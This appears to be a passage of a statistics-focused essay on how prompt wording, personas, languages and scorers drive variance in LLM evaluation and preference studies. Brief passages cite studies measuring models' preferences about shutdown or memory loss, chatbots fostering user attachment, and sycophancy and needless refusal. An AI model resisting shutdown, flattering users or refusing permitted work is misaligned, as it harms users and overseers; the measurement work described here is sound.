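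The highest figures come from *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on two fairness benchmarks. BBQ measures whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and Difference-Awareness measures whether it recognizes when groups should be treated differently. The researchers presented the answer choices in 11 formats, such as lettered, numbered or bulleted, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning. They ran each of the 22 resulting prompt templates five times. For every model and question category, they computed η², the share of the variation among the 110 scores that lay between templates. The median η² was 0.55 and 0.61 for the two BBQ scores, and 0.90 and 0.85 for the two Difference-Awareness scores.

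| Outcome | Prompts | Variance that the study divided | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices among numbers, names and cities | 50 paraphrases | one pair under one question, one model at a time | 1.3–19.5% |
| Originality of ideas | 10, some with new strategies | one response, 12 models together | 36.4% |
| Number of ideas | the same 10 | one response, 12 models together | 4.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 4 variants | the overall average | 2.7% |
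| Safety judgments | 5 variants | the overall average | under 0.5% |
| Fairness scores | 22 formats | an average over 200–250 questions, one model at a time | 55–90% (medians) |

### The range of templates

A study that uses more varied prompts will attribute a larger share of the variance to prompts. Of the 10 creativity prompts, one was a plain instruction and four were minor variations on it: a paraphrase, a change of format, a different order of information and a version full of typos. The other five changed the strategy. One told the model to think across domains such as art and survival, one told it to avoid generic ideas, and one told it that it was "the most creative person on the planet". Those three raised the average originality score from 3.49 to between 3.81 and 3.89, while the minor variations scored between 3.48 and 3.63.

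Repeating the decomposition on only the plain instruction and its four variations, using the published cell averages and standard deviations, lowers the prompt share from 36% to about 10% and raises the model share to about two thirds. The 36% is therefore a fair estimate of how much a user can gain by trying different prompting strategies. The 10% is closer to measuring how much the result depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent questions, which is what a preference researcher wants to know.

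In preference studies, changing the allowed answers can have the same effect as a change of strategy. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the concrete dilemmas as well as in the abstract comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings of values fell to about zero or below for many models. A study that counted these formats as templates would attribute the entire drop to wording.

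### One answer or an average of many

The creativity percentages are shares of the variance of a single response, while Messing's are shares of the variance of an overall average. The same components can produce very different percentages in the two cases because averaging shrinks some components more than others.

Suppose the researcher in the illustrative study collects ratings for 200 tasks in 4 templates, with 8 samples per cell, and reports the model's average rating. Its variance is

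item/200 + template/4 + interaction/(200 × 4) + noise/(200 × 4 × 8)

The template component is divided only by 4, since all 200 tasks share the same four wordings.

| Source | Component | Share of one answer | Contribution to the average | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 100 | 25% | 0.500 | 10.8% |
| Template | 16 | 4% | 4.000 | 86.8% |
| Item-by-template | 60 | 15% | 0.075 | 1.6% |
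| Noise | 224 | 56% | 0.035 | 0.8% |
| Total | 400 | 100% | 4.610 | 100% |

Wording causes 4% of the variance in one answer and 87% of the variance in the average. Noise is the largest source of variance in one answer and the smallest in the average. The first column describes how unpredictable a single answer is, and the second describes why another team's average might differ from this one.

The denominators also explain Messing's figures for sampling. In the safety data, repeated sampling is a large source of variance for a single item but contributes less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. Despite the second figure, a judge's answers to the same item can vary considerably, especially when the item is borderline.

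On MMLU, by contrast, wording barely matters on either scale. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts, so the variance between prompt averages can't exceed about 0.00007. A single right-or-wrong answer at that accuracy has a variance of about 0.13, so the general effect of the prompt accounts for at most about 0.05% of it. Items still contribute most of the variance of the average, even after their variance is divided by 200, because they differ so much in difficulty.

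The fairness scores are also averages, but over questions rather than prompts. Each of the 110 scores summarizes 200 or 250 answers, and all the scores use the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel. If the researcher in the illustrative study averaged 200 tasks within each template and repeated this several times, the variance between templates would be 16 + 60/200 = 16.3 and the variance between repeated runs would be 224/200 = 1.12. Templates would account for 94% of the variance in these averages, although they account for only 4% of a single answer's variance. A median of 0.90 is therefore compatible with a small effect of format on any one question.

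η² itself also inflates the estimates. With 22 prompts and five runs each, its expected value is 21/109, or 0.19, even if the prompts have no effect, because 22 averages of random numbers differ by chance. Subtracting expected mean squares corrects for this and turns the median of 0.55 into a variance share of about 45%, and the 0.90 into about 88%. Format still matters a great deal for these scores. In Tang and colleagues' data, the ranking of the 13 models changed drastically between formats, and some bias scores changed sign. They also report a 57-fold ratio between the most and least biased scores in one category, but this makes the difference look larger than it is because one score is close to zero. The two scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

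The Claude Haiku 4.5 data on numbers show the same reversal in a preference study. The question accounts for 19.5% of the variance of one pair's score, but about 98% of the variance of an average over 200 pairs that all use the same question.

### Models, items and the choice of outcome

Pooling several models adds the differences between them to the total variance, which lowers every other share. In the creativity data, the model accounts for 41% of the variance in originality, but this part is constant for any one model. The rest is the average prompt effect (36.4%), each model's departure from that average (12.1%) and noise (10.6%). Within a single model, wording therefore accounts for 82% of the variance instead of 36%. For the number of ideas, the same calculation raises the share from 4% to 31%. A preference study that analyzes models one at a time should compare its results with these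 within-model shares.

The pooled noise can also come mostly from one model. GPT-5.1 wrote 153 ideas per response on average, with a standard deviation of up to 188 in a single cell, while Mistral Nemo wrote 11, with a standard deviation of about 2. Based on the published standard deviations, GPT-5.1 contributed about 60% of the sampling variance in the number of ideas, so the 33.7% does not describe a typical model. Analyzing the logarithm of the count would reduce this problem.

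The number of items also affects the variance shares. All the creativity prompts asked about a plastic bottle, so the decomposition has no item component and its other shares are larger than they would be with many objects. Originality is also averaged over the roughly 48 ideas in a response, which removes much of the noise before the analysis. The noise share for a single idea's originality would be much higher than 10.6%.

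Prompts can affect scores through interactions even when their average effect is negligible. In Messing's safety data, the prompt-by-judge interaction accounts for 12.4% of the variance, compared with less than 0.5% for the prompt alone. A rewording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, and the two shifts nearly cancel in the average. The share due to prompt terms also depends on the scale, rising from 2.7% to 6.1% when Messing refitted the MMLU data on the log-odds scale.

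The raw score that a model computes for a token may be the most misleading outcome to analyze in preference research. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and analyzed the score of the next token. Templates explained more of the variance in this score than questions did in 9 of 11 models. The models are mostly old and have at most 4 billion parameters. More importantly, the templates' share of the variance includes shifts common to every option. These shifts cancel when the model chooses between options, so the share is a poor guide to how much wording affects preferences.

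## How much do personas and languages contribute?

A change of template is nearly always a nuisance in a preference study. A persona can be a nuisance or the thing under study, so its variance component can represent either noise or the effect of interest.

If a company wants to know which tasks its assistant favors, whatever role its customers assign to it, personas are a nuisance factor, and a large persona component means that a finding from one persona may not hold for the next. For a researcher who uses personas to simulate different respondents, they are a treatment, and a component near zero would mean that the simulated respondents all answer alike.

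### Main effects and interactions

In the opening example, the first model rated the sonnet 7 and the ledger 4, and the line "You are a retired accountant" changed these ratings to 5 and 6. Suppose the second model, which rated them 4 and 8, rates them 5 and 9 with the same line.

| Model | Persona | Sonnet | Ledger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| First | accountant | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
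| Second | none | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Second | accountant | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The persona reverses the first model's ranking of the tasks but leaves its average rating unchanged. The first model therefore shows a persona-by-item interaction but no persona main effect. The second model rates every task one point higher as the accountant, so its ranking stays the same. The difference between the two models' average shifts is a persona-by-model interaction, which cancels when we compare tasks. The persona changed only the first model's preferences, and that difference between the models appears only in the interaction among persona, item and model.

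An analyst who reports only the persona main effect would therefore miss the most important change in the table and might mistake the second model's higher ratings for a change in preferences.

Whether the persona-by-item component is error or signal depends on the question. Suppose the items are tasks rated from 0 to 100, and the variance is 100 for items, 10 for personas, 40 for persona-by-item and 250 for everything else. A researcher who wants a ranking of tasks that holds across personas treats the 40 as error. With one answer per task from each of ten personas, the generalizability coefficient is 100/(100 + 40/10 + 250/10) = 0.78. The 40 becomes signal if the researcher wants to know how one persona's tastes, say an accountant's, differ from the average. If the task averages are already well known, twenty answers per task from the accountant give a coefficient of 40/(40 + 250/20) =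 0.76.

A large persona variance component means only that personas change the answers. Testing whether an accountant persona answers like an accountant requires data from accountants.

### Personas that should make no difference

The most detailed decomposition comes from Priest's study of bank complaints, which measured decisions rather than preferences. Its 36 personas are writing styles for the customer, not roles for the model, and they combine two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,000 complaints in these styles, and a system called Jev then gave a probability to each possible remedy. The rewrites were supposed to keep the facts the same, so the style should not have affected the probabilities.

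The shares below are for Jev's probability of awarding money, and they leave out differences between complaints.

| Source | Share of the variance within complaints |
|---|---|
| Persona, the same for all complaints | 0.04% |
| Complaint-by-persona, shared by both rewriting models | 1.5% |
| Rewriting model, including its shift on particular complaints | 47% |
| Complaint-by-persona-by-rewriting model | 39% |
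| Option order and noise | 12% |

Persona effects that both rewriting models reproduced add up to about 1.6%. A bias can be consistent even when its variance component is small. When GPT-4o-mini decided complaints it had rewritten, it awarded money 0.47 percentage points more often if the style suggested a college education than if it suggested high school. Style had a larger effect on individual decisions, but in no consistent direction. Two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

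This result depends on having a second rewriting model. With only one, the 39% would have been indistinguishable from the complaint-by-persona term, and the 47% would have been absorbed into the differences between complaints. Going by the published components, personas would then have appeared to cause about 76% of the remaining variance (40.5 out of 52.9). A researcher who asks one language model to write a single description of each persona runs the same risk, because the persona's effect cannot be separated from that of the particular text.

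Priest interprets the 39% as mostly paraphrase, although the design cannot rule out persona effects that differ between the rewriting models. Such effects would push apart rewrites by different models even when the rewrites shared a persona, so they are compatible with the finding that these rewrites were 0.091 apart in Jev's probabilities when they shared a persona and 0.092 apart when they did not. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance, but the decomposition was post hoc.

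In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. One language model played the user, and eight others replied. The user was one of four characters: a 22-year-old student, a 34-year-old who writes fiction, a 41-year-old lawyer or a 58-year-old widower. Each character went through five conditions, such as growing affection or growing dependency. The researchers ran five conversations for each combination of character, condition and model, which gave 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. An AI judge scored every reply from 0 to 3 on each of seven signs of encouragement. These scores measure the models' behavior rather than their preferences.

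Characters accounted for 3.1% of the random-effect variance in the overall score, differences between conversations for 18% and the residual for 79%. These shares exclude model and condition, which were fixed effects in the regression and explained 43% of the total variance. Characters therefore accounted for about 1.8% of the total.

Singh and colleagues had decided in advance to call the character effect negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was 19.8%, so they reported characters as a minor source of variance and did not claim that characters make no difference. The estimate is based on only four characters. If character effects are normally distributed, a rough 95% interval for their 3.1% share of the variance runs from about 1% to about 31%.

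Each character always began with the same message, such as a question about homework or a request for feedback on a story, so the character component also includes the effect of the topic. The regression also has no character-by-model term, so if one model responded warmly to the widower and another cautiously, that difference would count toward the 18% attributed to conversations.

### Persona against base model

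In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) used personas as a treatment in simulated social networks. Each member had a persona and a base model, the language model that wrote its posts. The personas came from real accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) contained the account's name, biography and up to five old posts. The researchers rotated five base models across the personas to separate the effects of persona and model.

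The outcome was the number of comments each member received per post. It reflects choices by other language models, so it is closer to a preference than a benchmark score is. However, the feed ranked posts partly by how many comments they already had, so an early advantage could grow.

| Base models in the network | Base model share | Persona share | Base model, held-out data | Persona, held-out data |
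|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

The first two percentage columns measure how well each factor fits the data used to estimate it, and the last two measure how well it predicts held-out data. The −7% means that predictions based on the persona were worse than always guessing the average. The 5.6% beside it is almost entirely overfitting, because the four-model runs had at most 960 members in total, and forty persona labels would explain at least 4% of the variance among that many by chance.

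The base model's share also depends on which models took part. In the two-model networks it falls from 10.2% to 2.3% without the runs that included GLM-4, and rises to 25.2% without those that included Magistral. The persona's share exceeds the base model's when either GLM-4 or Qwen is left out. The increase from two models to four may also reflect which models took part, because the four-model networks did not include Gemma. Roytburg and Ippolito have firmer evidence for the effect of particular models. In 94% of the two- and three-model networks that included gpt-oss-20b, the members it powered received more comments on average than those powered by any other model.

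The personas barely affected the number of comments, but they did affect the writing. A simple classifier identified the persona behind a text 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing among 43 personas. The same method identified the base model 92% of the time. The classifier did 9 times better than chance at recognizing personas in Qwen's texts and 22 times better in Gemma's, which suggests a persona-by-model interaction. Researchers who use personas as a treatment should check for such effects before concluding from a small variance component that the personas failed.

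### Language, accuracy and stories

The broadest evidence on languages comes from benchmark accuracy. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models in 63 languages and found that some models did unusually well or badly in particular languages. This model-by-language component accounted for 6.9% of the variance on knowledge and understanding tasks (a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points in accuracy) and 9.4% on reasoning tasks (5.3 points).

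These shares apply to the variance left after the regression accounted for measured features, such as a language's resources and the similarity between a model's internal representations of that language and of English. That is why the component for language itself is only about 1.5%, even though language matters for accuracy. When the regression left out those features, languages differed by a standard deviation of 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning.

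Uppadhyay and colleagues think the model-by-language component almost certainly comes from undisclosed differences in training data. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their regression has no template term, so it cannot show how much a model's result in one language depends on the wording of the prompt. Applying the 7% to 9% to preferences would be a guess, because a model can be less accurate in Swahili without preferring different tasks, and vice versa.

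A study of gender associations comes closer to the design a preference study needs. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked eight models who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They also asked the models to write scripts, podcasts and other media about a person doing each one. Native speakers translated five paraphrases of the media prompts from English into Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Prompts about India appeared in both English and Hindi, so the effect of language can be separated from that of country.

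The models' direct answers broadly matched a survey of people in each country, but their stories contained more men. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the average was 0.72 points further toward male in stories than in direct answers. For the three countries outside the United States, the shift was small and not statistically significant in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba, about twice as large in Swahili, and absent in Hausa.

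Because each language had five paraphrases, a single odd sentence is unlikely to explain these differences. But the shift is a difference between two formats, so a larger shift in Hindi could come from the stories, the direct answers or both. Kazemi and colleagues used regression and did not estimate variance components for language or paraphrase, so their results cannot be compared directly with the shares above.

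### A language effect that depended on English

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of how chatbots describe companies, gives the clearest warning about language shares. It corrects Żatuchin's earlier analysis of 12,933 answers, which covered 20 brands, 15 prompts, three providers (OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity) and eight languages (Czech, English, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak).

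A separate, smaller language model classified each answer as negative, neutral or positive. Neutral answers scored 0, positive answers scored the classifier's confidence in its label, and negative answers scored minus that confidence. The scores therefore measure the tone of the text, and nobody asked the chatbots which brands they preferred.

A mixed-effects model attributed 26.5% of the variance in the scores to language and only 1.5% to brand. The language share depended mostly on the English answers, so it doesn't show that chatbots generally judge companies very differently depending on the language of the question. When Żatuchin removed the English answers and refitted the regression, the language share fell to 5.1%. Removing any other single language left it between 26.8% and 28.0%.

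The classifier labeled 591 of the 1,620 English answers as negative (36.5%), compared with 77 of the 11,313 answers in other languages (0.7%). Overall, 92% of the scores were exactly zero. A regression that assumes normally distributed noise with the same variance in every language fits such data poorly.

The English answers may have been more critical, but the classifier could also have caused the difference. Its developers trained it to judge sentiment in tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one of these that the study used. It may have missed criticism in Latvian that it would have detected in English. It also processed only the first 2,000 characters of each answer. Because it had no information about which brand was the subject, it could count criticism of a competitor or the whole industry against the brand. Without human ratings in each language, the data cannot separate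 these explanations.

The 15 prompts included requests for a description, for strengths and weaknesses, and for a recommendation, so the 1.1% share for prompts does not measure the effect of paraphrasing. Some prompts were about an industry and did not name a brand, which reduces how much brands can affect the score.

### Why the two shares cannot be subtracted

The 26.5% and 5.1% figures have different denominators, because the total variance was 0.0415 with English and 0.0145 without it. Their difference, 21.4 percentage points, is therefore not English's share of the variance.

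| Component | Variance with English | Share | Variance without English | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.01099 | 26.5% | 0.00073 | 5.1% |
| Brand | 0.00061 | 1.5% | 0.00032 | 2.2% |
| Residual | 0.02878 | 69.3% | 0.01323 | 91.3% |
| Total | 0.04150 | 100% | 0.01449 | 100% |

Removing English cuts the brand variance by almost half, but the brand share rises because the residual also shrinks a great deal. The English answers mixed zeros with strongly negative scores, so they varied more among themselves.

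Subtracting the variances themselves would not work either, because the size of "the English contribution" depends on how many other languages the researcher included. Suppose seven languages have the same average score and the eighth differs from them by d. The variance of the eight averages is d²/8. A gap of 0.30 gives 0.011, which is almost exactly the published language component. That gap is about right for English if the classifier's average confidence in its negative labels was around 0.8. With 19 other languages instead of seven, the same gap would give a variance of d²/20, or 0.0045.

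A variance component is also misleading when most of the variation comes from one outlier, in this case English. The estimated standard deviation between languages is about 0.10 in the full regression and 0.03 without English. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to a ninth language from the same region, because the other seven languages all scored close to zero. Even if we treated English as an ordinary language and assumed that language effects were normal, eight languages would give a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 60% for the 26.5% share.

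With so few languages, a study can compare the named languages and check whether removing each one changes the result. It can also compare English with the average of the others as a fixed effect, and model the remaining differences between languages as a random effect. It provides little evidence about how much languages in general would differ.

### Translation and scoring

Żatuchin recommends that qualified readers who don't know the classifier's labels rate a sample of answers in each language, with separate ratings for criticism of the brand itself. A first check that takes less work is to translate some English answers into Polish and score both versions. If the negative labels disappear, the classifier or the translation is responsible. Using two independent translators would help distinguish between these causes, just as Priest used two rewriting models and found how much depended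 on the rewrite.

A scorer can also work well in one language and poorly in another because languages express the same information differently. Kazemi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify the gender of each story's main character. It agreed with human annotators 97% of the time when both annotators had settled on a gender. But Swahili and Yoruba pronouns don't mark gender, so in those languages the scorer has to rely on names and other words. Researchers should therefore check accuracy separately for each language.

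Changing the scorer can alter conclusions even within one language. In CoMPASS, a second AI judge ranked the eight models in almost the same order as the first, but its scores for ordinary conversations averaged 1.21 instead of 0.29. Switching judges also changed the direction of 7 of the 24 main effects. If a study used one judge for English and another for French, a difference like this would look like an effect of language.

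Ratings and forced choices don't need a classifier, but they still depend on translation. The French verb "aimer" can mean "like" or "love", so a French question about how much a model would like a task may differ slightly in meaning from the English one. Comparing ratings across several independent translations of each template can show whether French ratings are higher in general or only for one wording.

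Translating the items is riskier, because an error there affects some items and not others. If the French phrase for "reconcile a ledger" sounds more like settling a dispute, the model may rate that task higher in French but rate the sonnet the same in both languages. The regression would then show a language-by-item interaction, as it would if the model's preferences really changed with language. Researchers can check whether the interaction persists by using a second, independent translation of each item.

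## When do two models really differ in their preferences?

To compare models, we need a longer version of the sum that we used for one model:

yₘᵢₜₛ = μ + aᵢ + bₜ + cᵢₜ + oₘ + dₘᵢ + fₘₜ + gₘᵢₜ + eₘᵢₜₛ

The new subscript m indexes the model. The mean μ, the item effect aᵢ, the template effect bₜ and the item-by-template effect cᵢₜ describe what the models have in common. The offset oₘ is how much higher or lower model m rates everything than the average model does. The model-by-item interaction dₘᵢ is the model's departure from the others on a particular item. The model-by-template interaction fₘₜ is the extra shift that one wording causes in all of the model's ratings, and gₘᵢₜ is a shift limited to one item in one wording.

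In the opening example, the first model rated the sonnet 7 and the ledger 4, and the second rated them 4 and 8. Each model's average is only 0.25 points from the overall average of 5.75, and that difference is its offset. The interaction is seven times as large. The first model rates the sonnet 1.75 points higher, and the ledger 1.75 points lower, than its offset and the task's average predict, and the second model does the reverse. Switching to template 2 moved the two models' sonnet ratings in opposite directions. That change belongs to fₘₜ if each model's ledger rating moves in the same way as its sonnet rating, and to gₘᵢₜ if only the sonnet ratings move.

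For a few named models, the lme4 formula treats the offset as a fixed effect and the interactions as random:

`rating ~ model + (1 | item) + (1 | template) + (1 | item:template) + (1 | model:item) + (1 | model:template) + (1 | model:item:template)`

An offset in a model's ratings may come from a response bias or from a real liking for every task, and we can't tell which from ratings alone. The model-by-item interaction is therefore the safest evidence that two models differ in their preferences.

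Forced choices remove the offset, but they measure utilities relative to each model's sampling noise. Suppose one model chooses the sonnet over the ledger 88% of the time (log-odds of 2) and another does so 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). If the first model's log-odds are also twice as large for every other pair, the two models rank the tasks identically, and the first answers more consistently. Dividing each model's utilities by their standard deviation removes this difference, but it would also hide any real difference in how strongly the models prefer things.

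### Ten models and 107,083 words

The largest study to separate offsets from interactions, by Kriegmair and Wulff, used word ratings rather than preferences. Ten open-weight models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, rated 107,083 English words at temperature 1, five times on each of 14 scales that psychologists had already used with people. The scales included valence (how positive a word is), morality, humor, gender association and five senses, such as how much people experience a concept through touch. The models produced 74.9 million ratings in total, or about 5.4 million per scale.

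Averaged over the scales, differences between words that the models agreed on accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the model-by-word interaction for 16.9%. Offsets and noise made up the remaining 51%. The interaction ranged from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for gender association, and was 22.6% for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is). So the models largely agreed about which words are positive and disagreed much more about which are masculine. Morality ratings had unusually large offsets, so differences in average morality scores would reflect how the models use the scale more than how they rate particular words.

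Kriegmair and Wulff checked whether chance could produce an interaction of this size. Using the estimated variances, they simulated ratings with no interaction and fitted the full regression to them, repeating this 100 times for each scale. The false interaction never exceeded 0.033% of the variance, so chance can't explain the observed one. With so many ratings, however, even a trivial interaction would have passed this test.

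A second test asked whether a model's departures on some scales predict its departures on others. The researchers used each model's predicted interactions (the BLUPs described earlier) on 13 scales to predict its interactions on the remaining scale, then repeated the prediction using the other models' interactions on those 13 scales. A model's own interactions explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as the other models' did, depending on the model. With the raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49. These results show that the departures are partly a stable feature of each model. They don't show how accurate the predictions were, because explaining 3% of the variance against 1% gives the same ratio as 60% against 20%.

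### What the interaction may contain

The offset captures only a uniform shift. If one model uses the whole rating scale and another stays near the middle, the difference goes into the model-by-word interaction, even though it is only a habit of answering. This probably explains only a small part of the 16.9%. If it came entirely from models stretching the shared differences between words, the standard deviation of the models' spreads would have to be about 73% (√(16.9/32.1)) of the average spread. Stretching would also make every model's departures follow the same shared pattern, so other models' departures would predict a model's ratings about as well as its own departures would.

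Misreadings are harder to exclude. If one model takes "bat" to mean the animal and another takes it to mean sports equipment, their ratings will differ on arousal, touch and several other scales, and this will look like individuality in the cross-scale test. The arousal prompt also ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, the opposite of the usual direction, so a model that sometimes ignored this would seem to have unusual opinions about exciting words. In a preference study, two models may likewise appear to differ in taste because they understood a task description differently.

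The more general limitation is that each scale had a single wording. (Valence used two prompts, one for positivity and one for negativity, and subtracted the second rating from the first.) All five samples used the same prompt, so the 16.9% combines dₘᵢ, which would persist in other wordings, with gₘᵢₜ, which would not. The cross-scale test helps a little because each scale had its own question, but most of the prompts began by telling the model it was taking part in a psychology experiment.

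Suppose that, in the illustrative study, 30 of the item variance of 100, 6 of the template variance of 16, 20 of the item-by-template variance of 60 and all of the noise are specific to each model, and the rest is common to all models. A study with one template would then estimate a model-by-item variance of 50 (30 + 20), but only 60% of that would remain if the wording changed.

For actual preferences, the surviving share may be much smaller. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, repetitive work or losing its memory between conversations. He used five methods, which he calls instruments:

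- a forced choice between two outcomes
- two tests that offer points at a rising cost, described in numbers or in words, and record when the model stops collecting
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth another
- a request that the model predict its own next choice

Each combination had five repeats. After dropping three models with too many unusable answers, Hung found that 12.4% of the variance that distinguished the models was a model-by-outcome interaction that held across instruments. The other 87.6% also depended on the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the 95th percentile of the instrument-dependent share was 36.5%, so noise alone can't explain the result. The generalizability coefficient for a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348 with all five instruments, and the published figures imply about 0.1 with one.

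Hung's instruments differ far more than paraphrases do, and a test of how much a model will give up may not measure the same thing as a forced choice. He also rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common spread. This removes offsets, but it would magnify the noise if a model barely distinguished the outcomes on an instrument. The 87.6% is good evidence that two models' preference profiles, each measured with a single method, shouldn't be compared as if they were permanent features of the models, but for these reasons it isn't an estimate of how much wording matters.

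### The variance of a difference

Suppose models A and B rate the same items in the same templates, and we subtract B's average rating from A's. The mean, the item effects, the template effects and the item-by-template effects that the models share are identical in both averages, so they cancel. With I items, T templates and S samples per cell, the variance of the difference is

2 × (model-by-item/I + model-by-template/T + model-by-item-by-template/(I × T) + noise/(I × T × S))

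The 2 is there because each model contributes its own departures and its own noise. If A and B had different items and different templates, nothing would cancel, and the full components for one model would replace the model-specific ones. For the illustrative study with 50 items, 5 templates and 2 samples, the contributions are:

| Source | Full component | Model-specific part | Divided by | Same items and templates | Different items and templates |
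|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 100 | 30 | 50 | 0.600 | 2.000 |
| Template | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1.200 | 3.200 |
| Item-by-template | 60 | 20 | 250 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| Noise | 224 | 224 | 500 | 0.448 | 0.448 |
| Sum for one model | | | | 2.328 | 5.888 |
| Variance of the difference | | | | 4.656 | 11.776 |
| Standard error | | | | 2.16 | 3.43 |

Both designs use 500 answers per model, but the shared design is much more precise. To match it, the separate design would need about two and a half times as many items and templates. For the same reason, comparing a new model with scores from a study that used other prompts is much less precise than running both models on the same prompts. A regression that omits the model interactions overstates precision because it treats all 500 answers as independent evidence about the difference. It gives a standard error of about 0.95 instead of 2.16.

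*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) measures how reliably models rate patients. For the same reason, it leaves effects common to all patients out of the error when it compares one patient with another.

The 2.16 applies to a difference between overall averages, which is mostly a difference in offsets. To compare tastes, suppose 25 of the items are creative tasks and 25 are administrative. The quantity of interest is A's gap between the two kinds minus B's gap. The offsets cancel within each model, and so do the model-by-template effects, because a wording that raises all of A's ratings leaves A's gap alone. The variance is

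2 × (2 × 30/25 + 2 × 20/125 + 2 × 224/250) = 9.02

so the standard error is 3.0, compared with 4.6 if the models had different items and templates. It would be larger if some wordings favored creative tasks more in one model than in the other.

Differences on single tasks are harder still to estimate. For the sonnet alone, the error in the difference between A's and B's departures has a variance of 2 × (20/5 + 224/10) = 52.8, so the standard error is 7.3, while the true differences between two models' departures on a task have a standard deviation of √(2 × 30) = 7.7. This design can show whether the models differ in their tastes overall, but a table of "tasks that A likes more than B" would be about half noise.

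Adding items doesn't reduce the model-by-template contribution. Even with unlimited items and samples, five templates would leave a standard error of 1.5 (√(2 × 6/5)) for the difference between averages. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an extreme real example, though it doesn't measure preferences. It compares four models in 36 prompt wrappers using probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The wrapper-by-model component was 13.4 times the item-by-model component. The generalizability coefficient for one wrapper was 0.018. It would approach only 0.021 with unlimited items, but 0.541 with unlimited wrappers. The published scores of the four models spanned 0.102 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their averages over wrappers spanned only 0.023.

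### When rankings reverse

A template can reverse the order of two models if the difference between their model-by-template effects is larger than the gap between their averages. If those effects have a variance of 6, their difference has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the models' true averages are 3 points apart, about 19% of templates will put them in the wrong order, even with unlimited items and samples. When the gap is 10 points, only about 0.2% will.

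A rank reversal shows that the models are close as well as sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to judge the answers of four other models, using a standard prompt and four paraphrases. The judge assessed quality rather than stating preferences. They measured the stability of the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the judge scored the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, tau was 0.18, models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, and one model's rank ranged from first to last. When the judge rated replies in everyday conversations, the ranking never changed.

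This contrast probably arose because the four models were nearly tied on the reading questions and far apart in conversation. Steadier judgments of the conversations don't explain it, because across the whole study, chance-corrected agreement between paraphrases on individual answers was lower for the judge prompt used on those replies (0.28) than for judgments of correctness (0.47). Anyone reporting reversals should therefore also report the gaps between models.

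A model's rank can also depend on how well the details of a prompt suit it. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the worked examples, answer labels and task descriptions in a common-sense benchmark, and one of seven models ranked anywhere from first to sixth. On some benchmarks, the settings that raised one model's score tended to lower another's.

Reliability coefficients summarize such instability, but estimating them well takes many models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks (social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal), both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to produce an answer. The generalizability coefficient for a model's overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, based on five models because the sixth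 had no valid sycophancy data. The estimate was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.00 with the data from before the study's exclusions, and 0.37 with a REML fit to all valid cells for the six models.

We should expect an interval this wide with five models. If their effects are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five values has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 8.3 times the estimate. The coefficient also measures whether models keep their order when both the benchmark and the scaffold change, which is a demanding test. Truthfulness and needless refusal are different properties, so a low coefficient doesn't mean that any one benchmark is unreliable. Likewise, averaging a model's liking for poetry, coding and office work into one score could give a low coefficient even if each preference were stable.

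Gringras's comparisons of individual models are more informative. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts and usually drops the answer options, changed the average score on the sycophancy benchmark by only 0.4 percentage points. But it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### One set of templates or a set for each model?

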